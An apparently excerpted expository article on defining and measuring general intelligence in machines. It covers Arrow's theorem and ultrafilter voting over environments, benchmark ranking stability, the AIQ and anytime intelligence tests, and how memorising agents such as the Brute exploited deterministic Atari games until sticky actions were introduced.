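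In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that a random environment has almost no chance of containing intelligent beings, but that the chance is much higher if we consider evolution. They conclude that testers should put other agents into the environments. A later proposal by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues selects these agents at random. Alexander objects that random programs are almost never intelligent, and that creating a method to generate intelligent ones would be nearly as hard as creating general AI. Breeding the agents, with the successful ones leaving more copies, would rely less on luck. But the tester would still have to choose the world they evolve in, and that choice would influence the result much as a choice of language does.

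### Is general intelligence possible at all?

These questions became part of a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to search many possible moves.

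Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also said it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

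LeCun and his co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that people are neither universally intelligent nor general in Hassabis's sense. They say that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system can be good at everything computable. Informally, they argue that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

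The energy argument works only if learning one task doesn't help with others. But a system that learns arithmetic can use it in many tasks without having to learn it again. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, although it can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for the system's capacity.

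The no-free-lunch theorem also has less bearing on people than it may seem to, because its average counts misleading patterns as much as reliable ones. An agent can be bad at most of the problems in that average and still be good at nearly all the problems anyone will ever meet. *General intelligence test*, an earlier forum post, used such theorems to argue that truly general intelligence is impossible. One commenter replied that the theorems are relevant only if we include environments where, for instance, something becomes less likely because it has happened before, and doubted that such an environment could physically exist.

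Legg's proof conflicts with one reading of Hassabis's claim. For every computable sequence, a Turing machine can run a program that predicts it, but no single program can learn to predict all of these sequences, even with the unlimited time, memory and data that Hassabis allows. His claim is therefore false if it means that one fixed learner could learn everything computable. It is defensible if it means that the same architecture could run a suitable program for each task, though this weaker kind of generality doesn't ensure that the system will find that program.

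The two sides disagree less about what machines will be able to do. In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, but he objects to calling that level general. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns.

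Restricting the goal to useful tasks avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, because useless tasks no longer count. But someone has to decide which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of utility open. Their measure is incomplete without one, just as Legg and Hutter's is incomplete without a reference machine.

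## Can environments vote on which agent is more intelligent?

Alexander's 2019 paper proposes a way to compare agents without averaging their rewards. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more in it, and a voting rule combines the votes to decide which agent is more intelligent. An agent gets one vote from an environment whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival there or 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by noting that for every environment there is another that differs only in multiplying all rewards by 10,000, so the size of a win may reflect only the units of the score.

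### A vote that goes in circles

The most obvious voting rule is to go by the majority. Suppose three agents earn these totals in three environments.

| | Chess | Translation | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B in chess and the maze, B beats C in chess and translation, and C beats A in translation and the maze. Each comparison ends two votes to one, but the results form a cycle, so no ranking of the agents fits all three results. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

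A tester can avoid cycles by counting how many comparisons each agent wins, but the order of two agents may then depend on a third. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows this with an example, treating the tasks in a benchmark as voters and AI models as candidates. In the example, nine tasks rank three models, and then a fourth model, D, joins.

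| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with 10 wins each and C has 7. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16. The order of A, B and C on each task stays the same.

### Arrow's theorem

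In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule has a fault of this sort. His theorem covers elections with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, at least two, who each rank all the candidates. The rule must turn any possible combination of these rankings into one overall ranking, without cycles. Arrow showed that no rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

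- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking also has A above B.
- **Independence:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, not on where anyone places C.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle. Counting wins always produces a ranking but violates independence.

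When the voters are environments, a dictator is one environment that determines the result of every comparison between agents. A rule with a dictator is therefore a single-environment test. Alexander rejects such rules because every agent would tie with a blind agent.

### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many environments. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that a voting rule for infinitely many voters can meet all of Arrow's conditions. As Alexander presents their result, every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence corresponds to an ultrafilter, and the rules without a dictator correspond to free ultrafilters.

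An ultrafilter specifies which groups of voters get their way when they all agree. We can call these groups winning blocs. They must follow four rules:

1. The empty group is not a winning bloc.
2. A winning bloc is still a winning bloc if more voters join it.
3. The voters who belong to both of two winning blocs are also a winning bloc.
4. If the voters split into two camps, one of the camps is a winning bloc.

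An ultrafilter is free if no single voter is a winning bloc.

Majorities break the third rule, which is why they can produce cycles. In the first table, chess and the maze form a majority for A over B, and chess and translation form a majority for B over C. Only chess is in both majorities, and one environment out of three is not a majority.

With finitely many voters, the four rules always produce a dictator. Suppose there are three voters and none is a winning bloc alone. By the fourth rule, voters 2 and 3 together are a winning bloc, and so are voters 1 and 3. By the third rule, voter 3 is a winning bloc alone, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of voters, by removing one voter at a time until a single voter is left. With infinitely many voters, this process never reaches a single voter.

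Alexander's method starts with an infinite list of deterministic environments and an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments count as winning blocs. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning bloc. The two are equally intelligent if the environments where they earn the same reward form a winning bloc. For any two agents, exactly one of three verdicts holds: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equally intelligent.

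This comparison never produces a cycle. If A beats B in one winning bloc of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both blocs. These shared environments form a winning bloc by the third rule, so the set of all environments where A beats C is also a winning bloc by the second rule. Adding a new agent doesn't change the order of the others, because the method already compares all possible agents.

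The drawback is that nobody can give a concrete example of a free ultrafilter. Every proof that they exist is non-constructive, and Alexander notes that giving an example is impossible in a sense that logicians can make precise. We can still compare some agents without one. A finite set of environments is never a winning bloc in a free ultrafilter, so if A beats B in all but finitely many environments, A is more intelligent whichever free ultrafilter we use. But if A wins in the even-numbered environments and B wins in the odd-numbered ones, A is more intelligent under some free ultrafilters and B under others.

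Alexander sees this as a way to reconcile researchers who define intelligence with those who think it can't be defined, since his definition depends on something that exists but nobody can produce. He doesn't offer the method for practical use, and it doesn't help a tester much, because two people who disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent can't look up the answer.

### What the list of environments decides

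A free ultrafilter rules out a dictator, but it doesn't guarantee a test that blind agents fail. Alexander's definitions allow any infinite list of deterministic environments, including one that repeats the maze with fixed lights forever. If A earns more than B in that maze, A wins everywhere on the list, and the whole list is always a winning bloc. The verdict therefore depends only on total reward in one maze, and the replayer ties with the reader. The maze is a dictator even though no single entry on the list is one. Kirman and Sondermann's phrase "invisible dictators", from the title of their paper, fits this case well.

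More variety may not help. Suppose the list cycles through all 32 arrangements of the five lights. This divides the entries into 32 groups, one for each maze, and exactly one group is a winning bloc. The maze in that group alone determines the result, so the blind agent that makes the right five turns for it ties with the reader, whatever it scores in the other 31. Alexander notes that his approach would break down with a finite set of environments. An infinite set of different environments can also fail, for example if they are all copies of one maze with rewards in different units.

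With other lists of mazes, the reader does rank above every blind agent. Suppose the nth maze has n junctions, and every light is green except the last, which is red. The reader gets a perfect score in every maze. To match that in the nth maze, a blind agent must turn left n − 1 times and then right, so a fixed sequence of turns can be perfect in at most one maze. The reader beats every blind agent in all the other mazes and is therefore more intelligent under any free ultrafilter. So the choice of list matters as much as the voting rule, and someone has to make that choice, just as someone has to choose the weights for an average.

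The fourth rule is also a problem for a measure of general intelligence. Suppose half of the list tests chess and the other half tests translation. One half must be a winning bloc. If it is the chess half, an agent that beats another in every chess environment counts as more intelligent overall, however badly it translates. An ultrafilter therefore can't give weight to both skills, as an average can.

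Alexander proves a similar result about a "team" that acts as agent A if its first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd. Under his method, the team is always exactly as intelligent as A or as B. If the first observation showed whether the task was chess or translation, a team of a chess player and a translator would get credit for only one of those skills. Alexander acknowledges that his comparisons are "a rather monolithic approximation" of real intelligence.

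### Benchmarks as small elections

Real benchmarks have a finite number of tasks, so free ultrafilters can't be used on them. Zhang and Hardt distinguish benchmarks that average scores from benchmarks that combine rankings. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, combines rankings, because it ranks models by how often they beat other models. Arrow's theorem applies to this kind, and the condition that fails is independence.

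Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models in each of eleven such benchmarks and searched for weaker models that, when added, would change the order of the top group as much as possible. In over half of the benchmarks, this could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the group's ranking.

They also measured diversity, on a scale from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings agree no more than random ones. More diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61, depending on how they measured the change in ranking. Their most stable benchmark was an artificial one that copied a single task 100 times, much like the list that repeats one maze forever.

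For seven benchmarks that average scores, they instead replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order. The correlation between diversity and instability was stronger here, at 0.77 or 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a diversity of 0.82, some model could move 86% of the length of the ranking. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, the figure was 33%. GLUE, an older set with a diversity of 0.16, was an exception to the pattern, at 72%.

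These figures describe the worst disturbance Zhang and Hardt could find when they were free to randomise almost all of a task's answers. When they had to leave at least 10% of each task's answers unchanged, the largest move still ranged from 18% to 71% of the ranking. Randomising half of a task's answers halves the gaps between models on that task, which affects the average in the same way as halving the task's weight. The experiment therefore shows how much these rankings depend on weighting all tasks equally. On this evidence, that choice matters more when tasks are diverse, as they need to be in a general test.

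### Averages need a common scale

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages because it concerns rules that use only rankings, and an average also uses the size of each score. Averaging satisfies unanimity, and adding agent C can't change whether A has a higher average than B. However, it requires scores in different environments to be on a common scale.

In the first table, all three agents average 2. If the designer multiplies the chess rewards by 10, the averages become 11 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C. The ranking within each environment is unchanged, but the overall ranking now matches the chess ranking. Zhang and Hardt warn that a task with unusually large scores can dominate an average and become, in effect, a dictator.

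Legg and Hutter's requirement that total reward never exceed 1 limits this problem but doesn't remove it. An environment where totals range from 0 to 0.001 satisfies the requirement and hardly affects the average. Halving all the rewards in an environment has the same effect as halving its weight, so choosing a scale is part of choosing the weights.

A common remedy is to rescale each task so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. But then the comparison between two agents again depends on which other agents are included. Suppose A scores 10 in one game and 4 in another, B scores 5 and 10, and a third agent scores 0 in both. After rescaling, A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.75. If a fourth agent then scores 0 in the first game and 20 in the second, A's and B's rescaled scores in the second game halve, and A leads by 0.60 to 0.50. The designer can prevent this by fixing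 the ends of the scale in advance, but must then decide what they should be.

### Letting the scores choose the tasks

Ordinary averages also count a task twice if the suite contains two copies of it. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, which corrects for this automatically. The method is based on a game between two players. One chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. The method ranks agents by their average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks. If several equilibria exist, it uses the one that spreads weight most evenly. Copies of a task share the weight the original would have had, so adding them does not change the agents' scores.

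Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. The agents included learning programs and a human player, who tied for first place. They concluded that the programs had seemed better than people because the set of games favoured programs. However, they used an equilibrium from a standard solver, which may not have been the most even one.

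Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found that Nash averaging discards most of the data. With eight programs on 54 Atari games, it put all its weight on four games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human and an agent that acts at random, all the weight again fell on four games, only one of which, *Breakout*, was among the original four. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks, only two tasks received any weight. Most of it went to web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 was not first, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

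This follows from choosing tasks adversarially, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harsh and takes control away from the user. Lanctot and colleagues also question whether duplicate tasks should always be ignored, since a tester may include more tasks that require a skill to give it more weight. Balduzzi's method also needs scores on a common scale. Without rescaling, it would put all its weight on one Atari game, *Skiing*, where every program scores below −10,000.

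Lanctot and colleagues prefer to let tasks vote, which requires no common scale. They tried nine voting rules on the eight Atari programs. No two of the 54 games ranked the programs in the same order, but all nine rules put Rainbow first. It beat each of the other programs in most of their head-to-head comparisons. Only A3C changed its position relative to the others from rule to rule, so the choice of rule mattered much less here than one might expect from Arrow's theorem.

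The rule they recommend, maximal lotteries, gives each agent a probability of winning instead of a place in a ranking. It chooses probabilities that no other set would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes. An agent that beats every rival gets a probability of 1. The three agents in the cycle get 1/3 each, which seems a fair description of a contest with no best agent. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this older voting rule in a more general form that takes the size of each win into account.

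### When the votes are related

Alexander mentions a possible loophole in his use of Arrow's theorem. The theorem assumes that voters can rank the candidates in any combination, but an environment's votes in different elections constrain each other. For example, an environment that votes for A over B and for B over C must also vote for A over C. Other voting rules might therefore exist, but Alexander conjectures that the constraints are too complicated to exploit easily.

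Researchers have had some success with a similar loophole in finite benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen et al., 2026) notes that a given benchmark doesn't produce every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The voters in this paper are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, instead of tasks. One condition that prevents cycles is that the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point on the line and falls with distance on either side. If the number of metrics is odd, majority voting then always produces a consistent ranking.

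Cycles occur in real data. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length. Gordienko and colleagues searched through groups of models and metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined. But cycles were uncommon overall. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings. Many of these combinations involved only three to five models, and the conditions that prevent cycles held less often for larger sets.

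How often majority voting gave a consistent ranking depended on what the metrics measured. With three measures of accuracy, it always did. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did 81% of the time. On another collection, OpenML, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, although on 21 of the others one model beat every other model. Voting therefore works best when the voters measure nearly the same thing, but a test of general intelligence needs environments that measure many different things.

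## What happened when averages over environments were run as tests?

Researchers have turned universal intelligence into tests that run on ordinary computers, but only by changing much of its definition. One of these tests ranked six agents in the order its designers expected. People and a simple learning program scored almost the same on another test.

### What an approximation has to replace

The weights in Legg and Hutter's average depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program might take only a few thousand bits to write, so the string would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

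The average also covers infinitely many environments, and a run in any of them may never end. Shane Legg and Joel Veness dealt with all three problems in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which introduces a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

They avoid calculating complexity by choosing programs at random, one coin toss per bit. Short programs come up more often this way, so the test needs no further weighting. An agent's score is the plain average over N sampled programs,

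Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ),

where V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one run with program pᵢ. This saves a great deal of work. Legg and Veness report that an earlier test had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

Each run lasts a fixed number of steps, up to 100,000. Legg and Veness had to replace Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward with a range of −100 to 100 for the reward at each step, because a tester can't tell in advance whether a program will respect a cap on the total. They decided against discounting because it gives the least weight to the last steps, when an agent has learned the most.

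### Random programs as environments

The sampled programs are in BF, a programming language with eight one-symbol instructions for moving along a tape of cells, changing the number in a cell, reading input, writing output and repeating loops. At each step, the program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions, then writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, to make some environments stochastic. They discarded programs that lacked either a read or a write instruction, and those that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation to respond to an action, since no general method can tell whether a slow program will ever finish.

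The first bit of each program determines whether the environment reverses all its rewards, as on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines. For example, a very short program reads the agent's latest action, a number from 0 to 4, and outputs it as the reward. After rescaling, action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. In the reversed version, action 0 is best. An agent that always plays 4 averages 0 over the two versions, while an agent that tries every action and then repeats the best one gets close to 100 in both.

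Legg and Veness report that an agent acting at random scored 0, as they intended. They didn't test a constant agent, but its expected score must also be 0, because its expected totals in the two versions of each environment cancel.

### Six agents in the expected order

Besides the random agent, Legg and Veness tested five that learn. The simplest, Freq, ignores observations, records the average reward for each action and usually takes the one with the highest average. Three are versions of Q-learning, a method from 1989 that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. The fifth, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

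Each test ran every agent on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which was too slow. In runs of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by the three versions of Q-learning from most advanced to simplest, then Freq, then the random agent. The learning agents scored lower in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly.

This is the order most researchers would have predicted, which is some evidence for the test. But many of the environments were very simple. Almost 40% of the acceptable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness looked at a variety of environments and found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but could not understand many with about 30. To get more precise scores from the same amount of computing, their software tested more programs of 20 to 40 symbols and corrected the average for this.

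### Repeating the experiment

Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague repeated these experiments with new samples of programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) lists how far his best score for each agent was above or below the original score, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | Runs of 1,000 steps | Runs of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
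| Q-learning, basic | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q-learning with traces | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q-learning with automatic learning rate | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents finished in the same order as before. MC-AIXI's scores differed most, perhaps because Legg and Veness hadn't published its exact settings. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI in runs of 100,000 steps, which averaged 47.5. Combinations in which MC-AIXI planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, compared with 49.5 for the rest, so the environments did reward some planning. The worst group of settings averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. An AIQ score therefore describes one configuration of an agent, and a tester who wants to compare two methods has to search for good settings for both.

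Vadinský did not reproduce one of Legg and Veness's findings. They had found much the same results with 2, 5, 10 or 20 possible actions, but in his runs every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and the ranking changed. He suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-action version too closely. Making the observations larger had little effect, except on MC-AIXI.

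Vadinský also examined what the sampled programs do. In some, the reward depends only on chance. Others give no observation, overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol, or do nothing but read and write. He doesn't say how common these classes are. His slides include a sample program whose only write instruction is inside a loop that runs only if the current cell isn't 0. If the tape starts blank, the program skips the loop and writes nothing, whatever the agent does. It still passes Legg and Veness's filter because it contains both read and write instructions.

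An environment like this adds nothing to the difference between two agents, and an environment without observations can't show whether an agent uses them. This may help explain why the best scores of different agents were fairly close. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, concludes that the test seems reliable but that its environments may not be complex enough. In a second paper from the same year, with the same main title, Vadinský uses this analysis of programs to improve the environments.

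In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) later used a patched version of the test to compare Q-learning with two deep-learning methods, PPO and VPG. The newer methods scored lower at first, and PPO learned faster than VPG, but with enough training all three reached similar top scores. They see this as a sign that the test is useful. It could also mean that the environments leave little room for a stronger method to score higher.

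### A test that adapts to the candidate

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a different approach, the anytime intelligence test, for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability. According to the forum post *AIXI-style IQ tests*, the test starts with simple programs and moves on to harder ones, skipping boring environments such as purely random ones. It adapts to the candidate's level, so the tester can get a score in a limited time.

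Ordering environments by difficulty requires a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes one by Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit, so a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has a complexity of about 120 bits. The running total for a program that never finishes eventually exceeds the complexity of one that does, so a computer can stop running it.

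Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted the environments. An agent that acts at random must average a reward of 0, as in the AIQ, and an agent must always be able to affect its rewards, whatever it has done before. The second restriction excludes many of the useless environments that Vadinský found in the AIQ.

### Twenty people and a table of numbers

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave people and Q-learning a simplified version of this test that didn't adapt to the candidate. Each exercise takes place on a board of cells connected by random one-way moves. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around the board and leave positive and negative rewards, ranging from −1 to 1, in the cells they visit. Both repeat the same fixed list of moves from different starting cells, so they are blind agents. The candidate sees the whole board but has to find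 out which character is which.

The boards had from three to nine cells, and the seven exercises took 350 steps in total, or a little over 20 minutes for a person. The participants were 20 PhD students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and abstract symbols, so that nothing on screen would suggest which character was Evil. Q-learning was run on the same 20 sets of exercises.

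People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 20 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the human advantage, calculated from the published test statistic, is about −0.09 to +0.05. Both did worse on more complex exercises, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

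Insa-Cabrera and colleagues count this result against the test. They don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so a universal test should have placed people far above it. Their objection relies on a prior judgment about who is more intelligent, much as Alexander relies on the judgment that a blind agent isn't intelligent. Without judgments like these, no result could show that a test of intelligence is wrong.

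The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The researchers had chosen Q-learning's two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. That is 4 billion steps of practice on similar environments, which people didn't get. But people could carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning started from scratch each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the main problem is the choice of environments. Weighting by simplicity makes simple patterns very common, and even the complex environments lacked rich interaction, because Good and Evil never reacted to anyone. The exercises also didn't reward knowledge that builds up over time. Legg and Veness suspect that the boards followed simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also object that the test departs from universal intelligence, because it draws its boards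 from a narrow class instead of sampling programs in a general language.

Results for simpler agents support these doubts. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) tested a "trivial follower", which moves to Good's cell if it is next to Good and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil. On one eight-cell board, the follower scored close to 0.5, Q-learning reached about 0.625 after 10,000 steps, and an "oracle" that knew where Good would go next scored about 0.83. The follower's score was about twice the human average, although it played on different boards and knew from the start which character was Good. Like the two-line rule in the random maze, the follower can't learn, so it would chase Evil if the characters swapped roles without its knowledge.

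### Adding other agents to the board

The scores may have been similar because the exercises didn't test social intelligence. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) therefore put several agents on the same board. They used the random agent, the follower, the oracle, Q-learning and two related learning methods, SARSA and QV-learning, on 100 boards of nine cells each.

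When each agent played alone, the three learning methods came close to the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps. When all six competed for rewards, the learning methods did no better than the random agent, while the follower and the oracle still earned rewards. Sharing all rewards equally, so that the agents had a reason to cooperate, didn't help the learning methods.

Even without the oracle and the follower, none of the three learning methods reached 0.02 in 10,000 steps, so strong opponents were not the cause of the low scores. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute them to the size of the tables these methods use. With one agent on the board besides Good and Evil, there are at most 648 arrangements of the pieces. With six agents there are about 38 million, so a method that learns about each arrangement separately will hardly ever see the same one twice. With only the three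 learning methods on the board, there are about 52,000 arrangements. After 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA scored close to 0.2 and QV-learning about 0.1.

The extra agents made the test much harder for Q-learning, but this doesn't mean that the test measured social intelligence. A random agent has no intentions to understand, yet it makes Q-learning's table larger just as a clever opponent does. The follower, which has no social skills, did much better than the methods that learn. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guess that people would still manage on a crowded board, which would finally separate them from Q-learning. They did not test this, though they say that repeating the human experiment with the extra agents would be extremely informative.

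### Newer tests for language models

Some newer tests apply similar ideas to language models and other generative AI. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests leading models on compression and prediction, using algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from. Its problems become steadily more complex, and it avoids questions that depend on human knowledge and expected answers. It is closer to Dowe and Hajek's demand for compression than to the AIQ's interactive environments.

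*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) presents an "AIQ Benchmark" that shares only its initials with Legg and Veness's test. It imitates parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard human IQ test, including vocabulary, working memory and visual puzzles. Software generates new questions at adjustable levels of difficulty, but people chose the types of question, so a program could still be written to handle those types, as Sanghi and Dowe's was.

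## Have blind agents scored well on real benchmarks?

Fixed lists of actions have outscored learning programs on the Atari games, one of the best-known benchmarks in reinforcement learning. More recently, programs that return the same text for every question, or no text at all, have scored highly on some benchmarks for language models.

### A console without randomness

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so its games calculated numbers that only looked random, starting from a seed stored in the game's code. Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* how programmers varied the game from one play to the next. Some games ran the calculation once per frame from the title screen onwards, so the numbers depended on how long the player waited before starting. Others used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

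A program can defeat both methods by pressing the same buttons at the same moments. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that lets programs play these games, also started each game in the same state. This made nearly all its games deterministic, so Alexander's lemma applied to them.

### The Brute

Researchers who worked on the platform wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, it keeps a tree of every action sequence it has tried, along with the rewards. After each game, it works backwards from the last step and updates the highest total reward it has found from each point on the path. In the next game it follows the best path so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It explores this way less often at points it has visited many times. It needs to try an action only once at any point in the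 tree, because the result will be the same next time.

The Brute can't search every possible list, so it concentrates on a few promising ones. This works fairly well because a single action makes little difference in most Atari games.

The Brute uses rewards to compare paths while it searches, so it isn't blind at that stage, but the search produces a list of actions that a blind agent could play. In a 2015 report, which used a different scoring method from the later experiments, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

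On five games, the 2017 paper compares the Brute with DQN, the first learning program to play a large share of the Atari games at a human level. Each program played for 50 million frames, or more than nine days of continuous play, and its score is the average over its last 100 games. The paper then repeats the experiment with sticky actions, which make the game's response to the joystick slightly random.

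| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Even without randomness, the Brute scored lower than DQN in *Beam Rider*, *Freeway* and *Seaquest*. A recording of DQN's actions would score about 32 in deterministic *Freeway*, but the Brute didn't find a sequence that scored as well in 50 million frames.

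### Sticky actions and the alternatives

With sticky actions, the game has a 0.25 probability at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. If the agent keeps asking for the new action, the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 1/180 of a second. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to this, but one that follows a fixed list of actions can't, so the delays add up. If the list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

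With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in *Asterix* and 90% in *Space Invaders*. It had practiced with sticky actions for 50 million frames, so it wasn't just replaying a list of actions it had learned without them. The Brute treats each history separately, and with random delays it hardly ever sees the same long history twice. DQN lost 11% in *Asterix* and gained 2% in *Space Invaders*. Sarsa, a simpler learning method, lost 18% and 19%, so sticky actions may lower an agent's score even if it doesn't rely on a list.

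Researchers had already tried other ways to discourage memorising, such as beginning each test with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. This makes no difference in *Freeway*, and in other games it only changes the starting position. Everything after that is still deterministic, so an agent can learn a separate list of actions for each start, like the agent that memorised two seeds in the maze. Starting from random points in a person's game has the same weakness. It also changes what a score means, because a player can win 21 points in a full game of *Pong* but not from a position late in the game.

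Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, which affects the whole game. But a single random move can lose the player a life in *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off. With sticky actions, a careful agent can stop moving early, and the game will probably register the change before the player reaches the edge. A third method varies how many frames each action lasts, but the agent can't respond to anything that happens during those frames.

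Hausknecht and Stone compared two versions of a program that evolves neural networks to play Atari games, one that memorised and one that trained with random disturbances. On 61 games, the memorising version did better when nothing was random. It did significantly worse under mild randomness, whether from random waits at the start, random actions or repeated actions. The less adaptable version therefore scored higher on the deterministic benchmark.

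The Arcade Learning Environment has included sticky actions since 2017, so researchers can now avoid this flaw by turning them on.

### Using lists to train an agent

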